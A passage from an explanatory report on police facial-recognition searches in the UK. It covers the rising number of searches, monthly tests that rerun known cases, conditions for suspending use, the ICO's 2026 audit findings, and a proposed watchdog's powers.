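The number of searches also matters. According to Wilding, police searched the database 3,360 times in 2014, nearly 20,000 times in 2021 and, after an upgrade to the algorithm, 85,000 times in 2022. At the same false positive rate, the searches in the year to March 2026 would produce about 87 times as many false results as those in 2014. Staff who could once study every result carefully may now have much less time to do so, even if the written procedure is the same.

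An agency can catch most unnoticed changes by rerunning searches whose correct answers it already knows. Each month it repeats the searches from the same hundred or so closed cases, chosen from those it used to test the threshold. If the results differ from last month's, the software, the settings or the gallery has changed, and the log should show which. The agency should not tell operators which searches belong to the test, so that the test also measures how they review faces.

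### When to stop

It is best to agree the conditions for stopping before anything goes wrong, since the people who rely on the search will be able to argue against stopping on the day. A reasonable list would include these:

- Police arrest or detain the wrong person after a search.
- The share of searches with a result leaves its normal range and nobody can explain why within a week.
- The monthly test gives different answers after no approved change.
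- The gap between groups passes a limit that the agency set when it chose the threshold.
- Searches are missing from the log.

The agency can usually stop without turning the software off. It can return to the last value that passed a test, allow urgent searches with a senior officer's approval, and investigate. If it can't tell what has gone wrong, for example because the log has gaps, it has no tested value to return to and should suspend all but the urgent searches.

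A force can stop its live cameras of its own accord. Essex Police paused its cameras before the regulator's auditors arrived, according to ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Thames Valley Police, by contrast, told Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but the officer handling his complaint saw no need to raise the case for wider learning, because national bodies were already reviewing face recognition. The reviewers therefore risked missing the kind of case they needed. A stopping rule should make such reports automatic, so that they don't depend on one officer's judgment.

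### What the regulator's audits found missing

The ICO audited a sample of police forces and published its findings in August 2026. The regulator supports police use of face recognition but found mixed compliance, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Forces did better with live cameras than with searches of recorded images. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* lists the areas that need urgent work.

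| Weakness the ICO found | Safeguard it undermines |
|---|---|
| Too little senior oversight, accountability and training | Control over who may change a setting, and informed opt-out |
| Unclear records of what data forces use, where it comes from and who receives it | Logs, and any later check on a wrongful arrest |
| Images from doubtful sources, or kept too long | A gallery that stays the size and kind that the agency tested |
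| Too few checks on accuracy and bias | Monitoring by group, and a reason to stop |

A force without clear senior oversight may have nobody who can refuse a request for a lower threshold, and a force that doesn't check accuracy has no accuracy figures to include in such a request. The sample was small, so other forces may be better or worse.

Outside scrutiny probably explains part of the difference between live cameras and recorded images. Live cameras stand in the street, campaigners film them, and a court ruling in 2020 led forces to pause them for nearly two years. Searches of the national database, which the public couldn't see, continued throughout. If so, publishing the threshold and the monthly figures for database searches would let the public do some of the checking that the regulator would otherwise have to do.

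The government's planned watchdog could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a police force from using facial recognition, and a legal code of practice would set rules for every force. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked for powers to audit and inspect as well as to enforce. He also pointed out that the government had not said which duties would be in the law itself and which in the code, or whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise.

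For default settings, the power to inspect matters more than the power to go to court. A watchdog can seek an injunction only over something it knows about, and in 2024 the regulators did not know that the threshold had gone up or come down again. A duty to report every change to a national threshold, with the evidence behind it, would be a small burden on forces. The bill had not reached Parliament by mid-November 2026, so the duty could still be added.
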